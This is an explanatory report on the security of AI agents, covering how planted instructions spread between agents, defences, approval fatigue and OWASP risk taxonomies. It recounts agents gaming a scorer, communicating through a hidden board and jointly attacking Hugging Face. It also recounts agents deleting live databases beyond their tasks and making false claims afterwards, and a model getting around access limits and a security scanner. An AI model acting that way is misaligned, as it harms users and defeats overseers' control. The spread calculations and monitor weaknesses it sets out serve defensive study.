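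Tests of the attack used chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the attacker's instructions, and later agents planned, summarised or edited its work. In some attacks, the last agent had to give the user a fraudulent message or a malicious link. Data theft required more cooperation, because one agent had to read the planted instructions, another had to add private records to the message, and a third had to write code that sent the records out.

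How far the instructions spread depended on what each agent could see. When all agents shared the full message history, even instructions without the copying step could reach later agents. Adding the copying step made the fraud, malware and false-content attacks succeed about 14 percent more often on GPT-4o and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. But it made data theft less successful in longer chains, probably because the agents had to copy the instructions while doing a complicated job.

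The copying attack still worked when each agent saw only part of the history, but it succeeded about 20 percent less often because one agent that ignored the instructions could stop it from spreading. Attacks without copying rarely got past the second agent.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the planted instructions, but the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 often copied the instructions incorrectly or failed to carry them out. A more capable model can do more harm once it accepts a planted instruction, so resistance and capability need separate tests.

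Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and remembered their conversations. One agent carried the instructions at the start. They had spread to every agent after an average of 4.7 rounds of conversation in a town of ten and 6.3 rounds in a town of twenty.

This happened only when the text also contained a line that made the memory system rate it as highly important. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the text's importance at 1.9 out of 10 on average, so agents retrieved other memories instead, and the instructions died out after about three rounds.

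### When an instruction spreads

Whether such an instruction grows or dies out depends on the number of new agents each carrier reaches, *k*, and the chance that each of them accepts the instruction and passes it on, *p*. Their product is the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates:

```
R = k × p
```

The instruction tends to spread when R is greater than one and to die out when R is less than one. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases.

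Suppose each carrier writes to four agents that have not seen the instruction, and each of them accepts it 20 percent of the time. Each carrier then creates an average of 4 × 0.2 new carriers, so R is 0.8. Starting from one carrier, the first round adds an average of 0.8 carriers, the second adds 0.64, and so on, for an average total of five including the first. If the chance of acceptance rises to 30 percent, R becomes 1.2. The average total then reaches about 32 carriers after ten rounds and keeps growing.

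An instruction can die out even when R is above one. If each carrier messages four agents, and each recipient has a 30 percent chance of becoming a carrier, all four refuse the first message about 24 percent of the time (0.7^4). Counting later rounds, an instruction that starts with one carrier eventually dies out about 60 percent of the time. An attacker can lower that chance by starting with several agents.

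In a chain, each agent writes to only one other, so R, the average number of new carriers each carrier produces, can't exceed one, and the number of new carriers can't grow. The instruction may still travel a long way. If each agent passes it on 90 percent of the time, it gets through five agents about 59 percent of the time, which is enough to be dangerous if the fifth controls a bank account. On a message board, a post that 500 agents read produces five new carriers on average, even if each agent has only a 1 percent chance of accepting the instruction.

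The calculation assumes that every carrier reaches the same number of new agents, that copies stay intact, and that each agent independently has the same chance of accepting the instruction. These assumptions don't hold in real systems. New recipients run out as an instruction spreads, which is why growth in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town slowed towards the end. An agent that keeps the instruction in memory can pass it on in many later conversations, which raises *k*.

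Assuming that agents decide independently is most misleading when they run the same model. Suppose one in five wordings of an attacker's message works on every agent and the rest work on none, so that agents accept 20 percent of the messages on average. With four recipients, R averages 0.8, which looks safe. But R is 4 for a wording that works, and an attacker can keep trying wordings until they find one that works.

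### Labels, narrow formats and votes

The experiments described so far used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence is mixed. The fixed attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried on cooperating agents failed on GPT-5.5, but *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system had an overall success rate of 31.2 percent. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2 percent, but the result comes from one system, and the people who designed the defences also tested them.

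Labels are the easiest defence to add. Lee and Tiwari's software put the sending agent's name before each message so that the recipient would not mistake it for a request from the user. On its own, this reduced attack success by only 5 percent. Combining the names with special characters that marked text from other agents stopped every attack, and combining them with an instruction never to change the user's request reduced attack success to 3 percent.

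Those results probably overstate the protection, because Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand. They had already found one way around the special characters, which then let through 76 percent of attacks when used alone. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later defeated similar markings. A sender's name also shows only who passed the text on, but Dana's payments agent needs a record that the account number originated in a stranger's email. Like labels on memory entries, this record protects her only if fixed rules enforce it, as they do in multi-CaMeL.

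A developer can also restrict what agents send to one another. Dana's inbox agent could return only an invoice number, an account number and an amount, each in a fixed format. The fraudster would then have nowhere to put instructions to forward her client list or to copy those instructions to the next agent. Error reports could use a short list of codes instead of free text, so that an attacker couldn't use the report to explain how to open a file.

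Tests by He and colleagues on two software-development systems offer some support for this. MetaGPT passes work along a chain, and the attack on its messages succeeded at least 76 percent of the time. ChatDev gives each phase a set goal and output. The attack never succeeded against the agents playing chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded 45 to 69 percent of the time against the chief technology officer and the programmer. The fixed outputs may explain why the attack failed against the first two agents, but those agents also took no part in writing the code that the attacker wanted to change.

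Lupinacci and colleagues found that a narrow tool can have a similar effect. They gave the second agent only a tool that tests the connection to a network address. On all three models they tried, the agent took the address from the message and ignored the attached malicious command. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool was `find`, which can run other programs.

Restricting messages between agents to a narrow format limits what an attacker can ask for but doesn't make the contents true. A fraudster's account number still fits a format that requires eight digits. Strict formats also make agents less flexible. For example, an agent that can send only five error codes can't explain an unusual problem.

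Developers sometimes have several agents check a decision by majority vote. If a false invoice independently fools each of three agents 20 percent of the time, the majority approves it only about 10 percent of the time. If it fools each agent 60 percent of the time, the majority approves it about 65 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single agent.

A vote among three copies of one model reading the same invoice may be little better than one opinion, because the copies aren't independent. Using different models adds only limited protection, since the same attack can work on several of them. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, one version of the malicious prompt, sent through another agent, worked on all 18 models, which came from several companies. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too.

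Agreement between checkers is stronger evidence when they have different information. For example, one agent could compare the account number with Dana's supplier register without seeing the email, although a policy engine can make that comparison without a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. It lists communication between agents through unauthorised channels as one of their misaligned actions.

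METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

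Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. At first they mostly asked one another for help, but soon some were assigning work to others. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to further agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

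These assignments spread differently from Lee and Tiwari's instructions. Agents could divide a goal into new tasks and describe each one in their own words, without having to copy a fixed text. A filter that looks for repeated text would miss many of these assignments.

Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and tried to recruit them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might help the group. Some of the agents they persuaded crashed or ended their own runs as a result.

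When the attack on Hugging Face began to make progress, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

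METR suggests that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. A researcher pointed out that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, which could explain their behaviour, but METR did not investigate this explanation. If so, the training that makes agents useful in a team also led them to act on messages from agents with no authority over them.

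About 95 percent of the agents ran the same research model, and most of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement among 700 agents was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 700 people judging independently. One agent had the board's approval before it submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to help analyse the records, and one of these agents cited that approval as a reason to consider the submission less concerning.

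METR's account has limits for the same reason. Its investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that it may have exaggerated how well the studied agents coordinated. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR reports that no unexplained removal was important to its conclusions.

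Signed messages would not have prevented any of this, since the agents really had written what they posted. OpenAI had relied on keeping the agents apart, and once they could communicate, they persuaded one another. Developers who design safe messaging between agents therefore also have to look for unintended channels, such as any shared service that one agent can write to and another can read.

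## Harm without an attacker, and misleading requests for approval

No outsider told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to attack anyone. An agent can also do harm simply by acting on its own mistake. A filter for planted instructions won't catch this, because there are none. Asking a person to approve the action may not help either, because the mistaken agent often writes the approval request.

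### How one mistake grows

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to check whether she has paid Corner Print's March invoice, and to pay it if she hasn't. The assistant searches her inbox for "Corner Print receipt". Corner Print calls its receipts "payment confirmations", so the search returns nothing, and the model writes that the March invoice is unpaid. The empty result showed only that no email matched those words. But the claim that the invoice is unpaid is now in the context, and the model reads it before writing each later message. The model then calls `pay_invoice`, and Dana pays the £480 a second time.

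A model can also invent a fact, such as a due date that the invoice doesn't contain. OWASP uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for false information that an agent generates and then reinforces through its memory, its tools or other agents. In its example, one agent misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and later agents accept that reading and act on it.

Many developers have the model review its own work before it acts. This can catch mistakes visible in the text, such as a wrong total. It is less effective against Dana's double payment, because the model rereads a context in which the search result, the conclusion and the planned payment are consistent. OWASP warns that self-critique can reinforce a false claim, but does not measure how often this happens. A review is more likely to help if it adds information, such as Dana's bank statement.

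Even rare mistakes matter in a long job. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and each step is right 98 percent of the time as long as all the earlier ones were. The chance that every step is right is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so one job in three goes wrong somewhere. A check after each step can raise that figure, depending on how good the check is:

| Check after each step | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 20 do |
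|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% |
| Corrects half of the mistakes | 99% | 82% |
| Corrects nine in ten mistakes | 99.8% | 96% |
| Corrects half of the mistakes but spoils 1% of correct steps | 98.02% | 67% |

The last check does not help, because it introduces about as many mistakes as it removes. Self-review also tends to miss certain kinds of mistake. If half of all mistakes are misreadings that the model repeats on every review, a check that corrects nine in ten of the other mistakes raises the chance of success to only about 80 percent.

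Restarting the whole job can also help, since two independent attempts would give an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But the second attempt must not repeat the mistake, and someone has to notice that the first one failed and undo its effects. Restarting would not recover Dana's second £480, for example.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

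Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, including eleven times in capital letters. This "code freeze" existed only as text in the model's context, and SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce it. SaaStr also had not realised that the app used a single database for testing and live data, so the agent could destroy live records while working on a test version.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr describes the agent's claim as deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so a wrong guess would explain the claim equally well. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that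 he would now challenge such a claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating test databases from live ones. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the agent can no longer modify a live database. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the test database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A user who publishes without checking these changes could still lose live data to an agent's mistake.

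### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

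To do this, it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored its backups on the same volume, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies to find their bookings missing.

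Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it didn't cover the programming interface, which the agent used. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the website, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

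### Error, ambiguity and disobedience

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its safety rules. Crane treats this as a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, when asked for an explanation, and a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. Lemkin's agent likewise said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.

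To diagnose an error, investigators need records from before the action that show what the tools had returned and whether the model had written something false, such as that the volume belonged only to staging. They should also ask whether the action would have been acceptable if that had been true. At PocketOS it would not have been, because nobody had asked the agent to delete any volume or use that token. A wrong guess may explain how much damage the agent did, but not why it went beyond its task.

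An instruction is ambiguous if a reasonable reader could take it in more than one way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In such cases, the main evidence is the exact wording of the instruction and everything else the model had read. Investigators can also rerun the task several times with a clearer instruction and see whether the behaviour stops.

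The claim that an agent pursued a goal against its instructions needs more evidence. The prohibition must have been in the context and clearly covered the action, and the records should show that the model considered it and went ahead anyway. In its reply, Crane's agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke that rule only if the rule is read broadly.

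OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clearer example. An internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model got past a restriction on outside access to post them there. The instructions conflicted, but the word "only" made it fairly clear that the model should not use GitHub. In another case, the model wrote openly in its reasoning text and its comments to the user that it was taking steps to get around a security scanner. It was still trying to complete its assigned task, so an agent can disobey without having any goal of its own.

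Lemkin warned the model repeatedly, so ambiguous instructions probably don't explain what happened at Replit. But his warnings don't show whether the model disregarded the freeze or lost track of it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. An operator can block a harmful action without knowing its cause, but needs to know the cause to decide whether clearer instructions, better information or a different model would prevent the next one.

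### How well people catch bad actions

Dana's assistant might ask her, "Pay Corner Print the outstanding £480?" The word "outstanding" repeats the mistake she needs to catch. A hijacked assistant could ask the same question while preparing to pay a fraudster's account. In both cases Dana sees the model's conclusion but none of the evidence for it. OWASP adds that people become less sceptical of an agent as they come to trust it, which an attacker can exploit.

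Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93 percent. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62 percent of all users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

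Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the request appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more others.

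Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through.

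Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no real consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The exact detection rate may not hold in other settings, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from people used to clicking "approve".

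Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

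### Too many requests

Careful review also takes time. If agents send 200 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, one reviewer working without a break can handle only 120, so the queue grows by 80 every hour. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide each request in 18 seconds, which is hardly enough to find out what an unfamiliar command does. OWASP treats the overloading of human reviewers as a separate threat, since an attacker can cause it deliberately.

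One remedy is to request approval less often. If only 10 of the 200 requests could do serious or irreversible harm, the reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour. Fixed rules in a policy engine can pick out those ten. The agent should not choose them, because the same mistake that makes an action dangerous can make it look harmless to the agent. If the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting test data, it would probably have rated the deletion as low-risk.

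A fixed rule that Dana must approve any payment over £1,000 would still allow ten payments of £900 without approval, unless it also limited the daily total. OpenAI responded to a similar problem by adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

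### Showing the action itself

Software can write the approval request directly from the tool call, without using the agent's description. For the double payment, Dana might see this:

```
Pay:             £480.00
To:              Corner Print, account 40112233
Account number:  matches your supplier register
Last payment:    £480.00 to this account, 9 days ago
```

The last line comes from the bank's records and would probably alert her. If she saw only the raw call, `pay_invoice` with a name, a number and an amount, she could easily miss the duplicate.

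Anthropic's auto mode applies the same principle to a machine reviewer. The classifier, the model that judges each action, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier with a plausible excuse, and found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent took an account number from a genuine invoice or invented it.

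Showing the action helps only if the reviewer reads and understands it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even though they could see it. A long script is hard to judge at a glance, and part of an action can be out of view, as in the WhatsApp attack.

### Making actions reversible

A mistaken approval does less damage if someone can undo the action. Fokou proposes that software save a system's state before any destructive action so that it can restore that state afterwards. Railway's 48-hour delay before permanent deletion achieves much the same. The delay works only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours and the agent's credentials don't allow it to cut the delay short or delete the backups.

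People also need to know what an undo function covers. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback normally leaves the database unchanged. Users can include the test database, but have to restore the live one separately. Someone who clicks the rollback button after a deletion could wrongly assume that the data is back.

Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, can't be undone, but a delay can give the user time to cancel them. Dana's assistant could schedule its payments for the next morning and send her a single list of them each evening. She would see two payments of £480 to Corner Print side by side, and could cancel one before the money left her account.

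### The case for asking a person

People sometimes know things that an agent can't find with its tools. Dana may remember paying the March invoice, or she can call the printer to check. She is also the best person to explain what an ambiguous request meant. Anthropic's testers had no comparable knowledge of their project, and the danger was visible in the command itself. Their results are therefore strong evidence against frequent, routine requests for approval, but much weaker evidence against asking someone like Dana about an occasional payment.

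Claude Code's users seem to take larger decisions more seriously. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people read plans before answering. The agent may not follow an approved plan, so software still has to check its later actions.

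Automated reviewers make mistakes that a user could correct. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's classifier let 17 percent through. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

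For such decisions, the software can require a step that takes more thought than a click. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Before the first payment to a new account, Dana's bank could ask her to phone the supplier on a number she already had and then type in the account number. That would take a few minutes, but she would be checking the payment against a source other than the assistant's message.

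## Risk taxonomies written for agents

Dana's studio could lose money because of a planted email, a false note in memory, a misleading report from another agent or a mistake. A developer who has read about one of these may not think of the others. Security specialists have therefore drawn up risk taxonomies, sorted lists of what can go wrong that give each item a name and usually a code.

Shared names for risks save time. When a tester reports "memory poisoning", the developer knows to check the assistant's stored notes as well as today's inbox.

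Taxonomies also help with threat modelling, a structured way to work out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. OWASP uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by people who do this work: what is the team building, how could it fail or be attacked, how will the team respond, and is that response good enough? A taxonomy helps most with the second question, because people tend to think of attacks they have already seen.

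A risk taxonomy can also help a team plan tests. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent handles employees' expense claims. An attacker makes it send reviewers thousands of trivial approval requests so that they approve a large fraudulent claim without checking it carefully. A tester could simulate this with made-up claims and count how many fraudulent ones the reviewers approve.

STRIDE, a well-known threat-modelling method that predates language models, sorts software threats into six kinds, including spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege. OWASP thinks such methods need to be extended for AI. One difficulty is that an agent can do serious harm without anyone gaining a new privilege. Dana's assistant, for example, is already allowed to pay invoices, so a fraudster only has to change which account it pays.

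### Four ways to sort the same attack

Suppose Dana's assistant reads the fraudster's email in March, saves the false account number and pays that account in April. OWASP classifies risks by threat and would call this memory poisoning. MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, classifies them by architectural layer, so a developer would start from the part of the system that stores the account number. MITRE ATLAS classifies them by attacker technique, so an analyst would list the fraudster's steps in order. Microsoft classifies them by failure mode, meaning a way the agent itself goes wrong.

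Which of these taxonomies is most useful depends on what information the reader already has. A designer with a diagram of the system can use one organized by layer to check each layer in turn, while someone investigating a theft can use one organized by technique to classify the actions in a log.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into broader groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These groups can help a manager assign responsibility, but they are too broad for planning a test.

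### OWASP's Threats and Mitigations taxonomy

OWASP published version 1.0 of its taxonomy in February 2025, with 15 threats numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1 added T16 and T17 in December 2025. The taxonomy covers only threats that agents introduce or change, and OWASP refers readers to its other guides for the rest.

Readers find the threats that apply to their agent by answering six questions about its design:

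1. Does the agent work out for itself which steps will achieve its goals?
2. Does it rely on stored memory to make decisions?
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or connections to other software?
4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need people in order to achieve its goals or work properly?
6. Does it rely on several agents that interact?

Each "yes" leads to a group of threats:

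| Question | Code | Threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T6 | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plans or objectives |
| 1 | T7 | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions to reach its goal, sometimes while seeming to comply |
| 1 | T8 | Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to trace what the agent did |
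| 2 | T1 | Memory Poisoning | An attacker puts false or malicious content in the agent's memory |
| 2 | T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A plausible falsehood spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
| 3 | T2 | Tool Misuse | An attacker gets the agent to abuse tools it is allowed to use |
| 3 | T3 | Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed or inherited permissions |
| 3 | T4 | Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
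| 3 | T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets malicious code to run where the agent runs its own (RCE is remote code execution) |
| 3 | T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A |
| 3 | T17 | Supply Chain Compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or other component becomes part of the agent |
| 4 | T9 | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or agent, or steals an agent's long-term identity |
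| 5 | T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker gives reviewers more than they can properly check |
| 5 | T15 | Human Manipulation | An attacker uses people's trust in the agent to mislead them |
| 6 | T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| 6 | T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring |
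| 6 | T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another |

For Dana's single assistant, which keeps notes and asks her to approve some payments, the answer to each of the first five questions is yes, so 14 of the 17 threats apply. If the assistant kept no notes, the answer to the second question would be no, and only 12 would apply.

Dropping T5 on that basis would be a mistake. The assistant paid the March invoice twice because it wrongly wrote that the invoice was unpaid and acted on that claim in the same session, without saving anything. OWASP counts the record of the current session as short-term memory, so a careful reader would still answer yes, but the phrase "stored memory" could easily lead others to answer no.

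A single fraud can also fall under several codes. If the fraudster's email makes the assistant pay the wrong account, the attacker has manipulated its goal (T6) and misused its payment tool (T2). OWASP mentions agent hijacking under both. If the assistant only shows Dana the false account number and she makes the transfer herself, the fraud is human manipulation (T15), for which OWASP gives a nearly identical invoice fraud as an example. If the number came from a saved note, T1 applies too.

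This overlap does little harm when a team uses the taxonomy as a checklist. It matters more when someone counts incidents by code, because the totals depend on which step of each attack the person filing it focused on. The overlap can also affect which defence a team chooses. For tool misuse, OWASP recommends checking calls before they run, while for human manipulation it recommends filtering the agent's answers and limiting its ability to show links. Checking the account number against Dana's supplier register would help in every version of the fraud, as long as someone also did it before any payment she made by hand.

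Version 1.1 is inconsistent about supply chains. It lists supply chain compromise as T17, with scenarios and defences, but an earlier passage still states that OWASP has introduced no new threat for supply chains because its list for LLM applications already covers them. The passage is probably left over from version 1.0, which ended at T15, so the threat table is the better guide.

One of the two scenarios for T17 is the Amazon Q attack, which fits well because the attacker got malicious text into an official release. The other is the Replit deletion, in which nobody is known to have tampered with any component. OWASP blames that incident on poor separation of test and live systems, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts. These are real weaknesses, but a team trying to prevent a similar deletion is unlikely to look under supply chains.

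The taxonomy groups its defences into six playbooks, which roughly follow the six questions. Each playbook has steps for prevention, response and monitoring. The memory playbook advises developers to record the source of every update and to check an entry before the agent keeps it for later sessions. If something looks wrong, they can check the entry again or restore an earlier snapshot. The tools playbook recommends granting access only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. It also recommends destroying each sandbox after use so that malicious code cannot persist into the next task.

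### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), gives an incident for six of the ten entries. The codes begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. The third column paraphrases the short definitions in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead.

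| Code | Name | Meaning | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or passes on authority it should not have | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on poisoned or fake tools, prompts, models or other agents | GitHub MCP exploit |
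| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false content that affects the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows | None |
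| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker uses people's excessive trust to get harmful actions approved | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

Summaries of the list give some risks different names, probably because their writers worked from drafts. Even Sotiropoulos's slides call ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" in one place and ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection" in others, including a slide marked as a release candidate. The codes are the same, so they are safer to cite than the names.

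OWASP has a second list of ten agent risks, from AIVSS, its project for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities. OWASP orders this list by how severe experts judged each risk to be, starting with "Agentic AI Tool Misuse" and "Agent Access Control Violation", so someone who refers to OWASP's top agent risk might not mean goal hijacking.

OWASP released a public draft of the Agentic Top 10 and revised it after consultation. Sotiropoulos lists NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus, JPMorgan, AWS and Microsoft among those consulted. A review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Cisco. OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 contributors, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of hundreds, perhaps because they include everyone who commented. The list combines reports of real incidents with expert opinion, so it depends partly on judgement.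 Many of the people who drew it up work for companies that sell agents or security products, which gives them relevant experience but also a commercial interest.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". The incidents they name support this only in part, because EchoLeak, the GitHub exploit, the Gemini attack and the attack on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, were demonstrations by researchers. In the Auto-GPT attack, the security firm Positive Security had the agent visit a web page that told it to download and run a script. The agent ran the script inside a container, a kind of sandbox, and the commands then exploited configuration mistakes to break out and run on the host computer.

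The attack on Amazon Q was real, but the malicious code never ran. Only the Replit agent deleted a user's data, and no attacker was involved. The six incidents are therefore good evidence that these failures can happen, but they don't show how common each one is. Among later events, the PocketOS deletion in April 2026 fits ASI03, because the agent used a token with far more authority than its task required, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit ASI10.

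The taxonomy OWASP updated the same month lists the Amazon Q attack and the Replit deletion as examples of supply chain compromise, while the Top 10 lists Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of a rogue agent. Both labels make sense for Amazon Q, since the attack began with a compromised release and would have ended with the assistant misusing its tools. "Rogue" is harder to justify for Replit, because the records don't show whether the agent disregarded the code freeze or lost track of it.

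Some threats from the longer taxonomy have no entry of their own in the Top 10, including resource overload (T4), untraceable actions (T8) and overwhelmed reviewers (T10). ASI09 covers people who trust an agent too much, but even a sceptical reviewer can miss a bad request when checking 200 an hour. A team that plans its tests from the Top 10 alone could easily leave out reviewer overload.

### Which entries matter for which agent

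Sotiropoulos suggests which entries to concentrate on for eight kinds of deployment, and rates how complex the risk is for each:

| Deployment | Complexity of risk | Entries to concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into a product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Low | ASI01, 06, 09 |
| Agent connected to company data, such as Salesforce Einstein | Low to medium | ASI01, 02, 03, 09 |
| Coding tool, such as Replit or Cursor | Low to medium | ASI01, 02, 05, 09, 10 |
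| Agent that staff build without programming | Medium to high | ASI01, 02, 03, 05, 09 |
| Single agent that a company develops itself | Medium to high | ASI01, 02, 03, 05, 06, 09, 10 |
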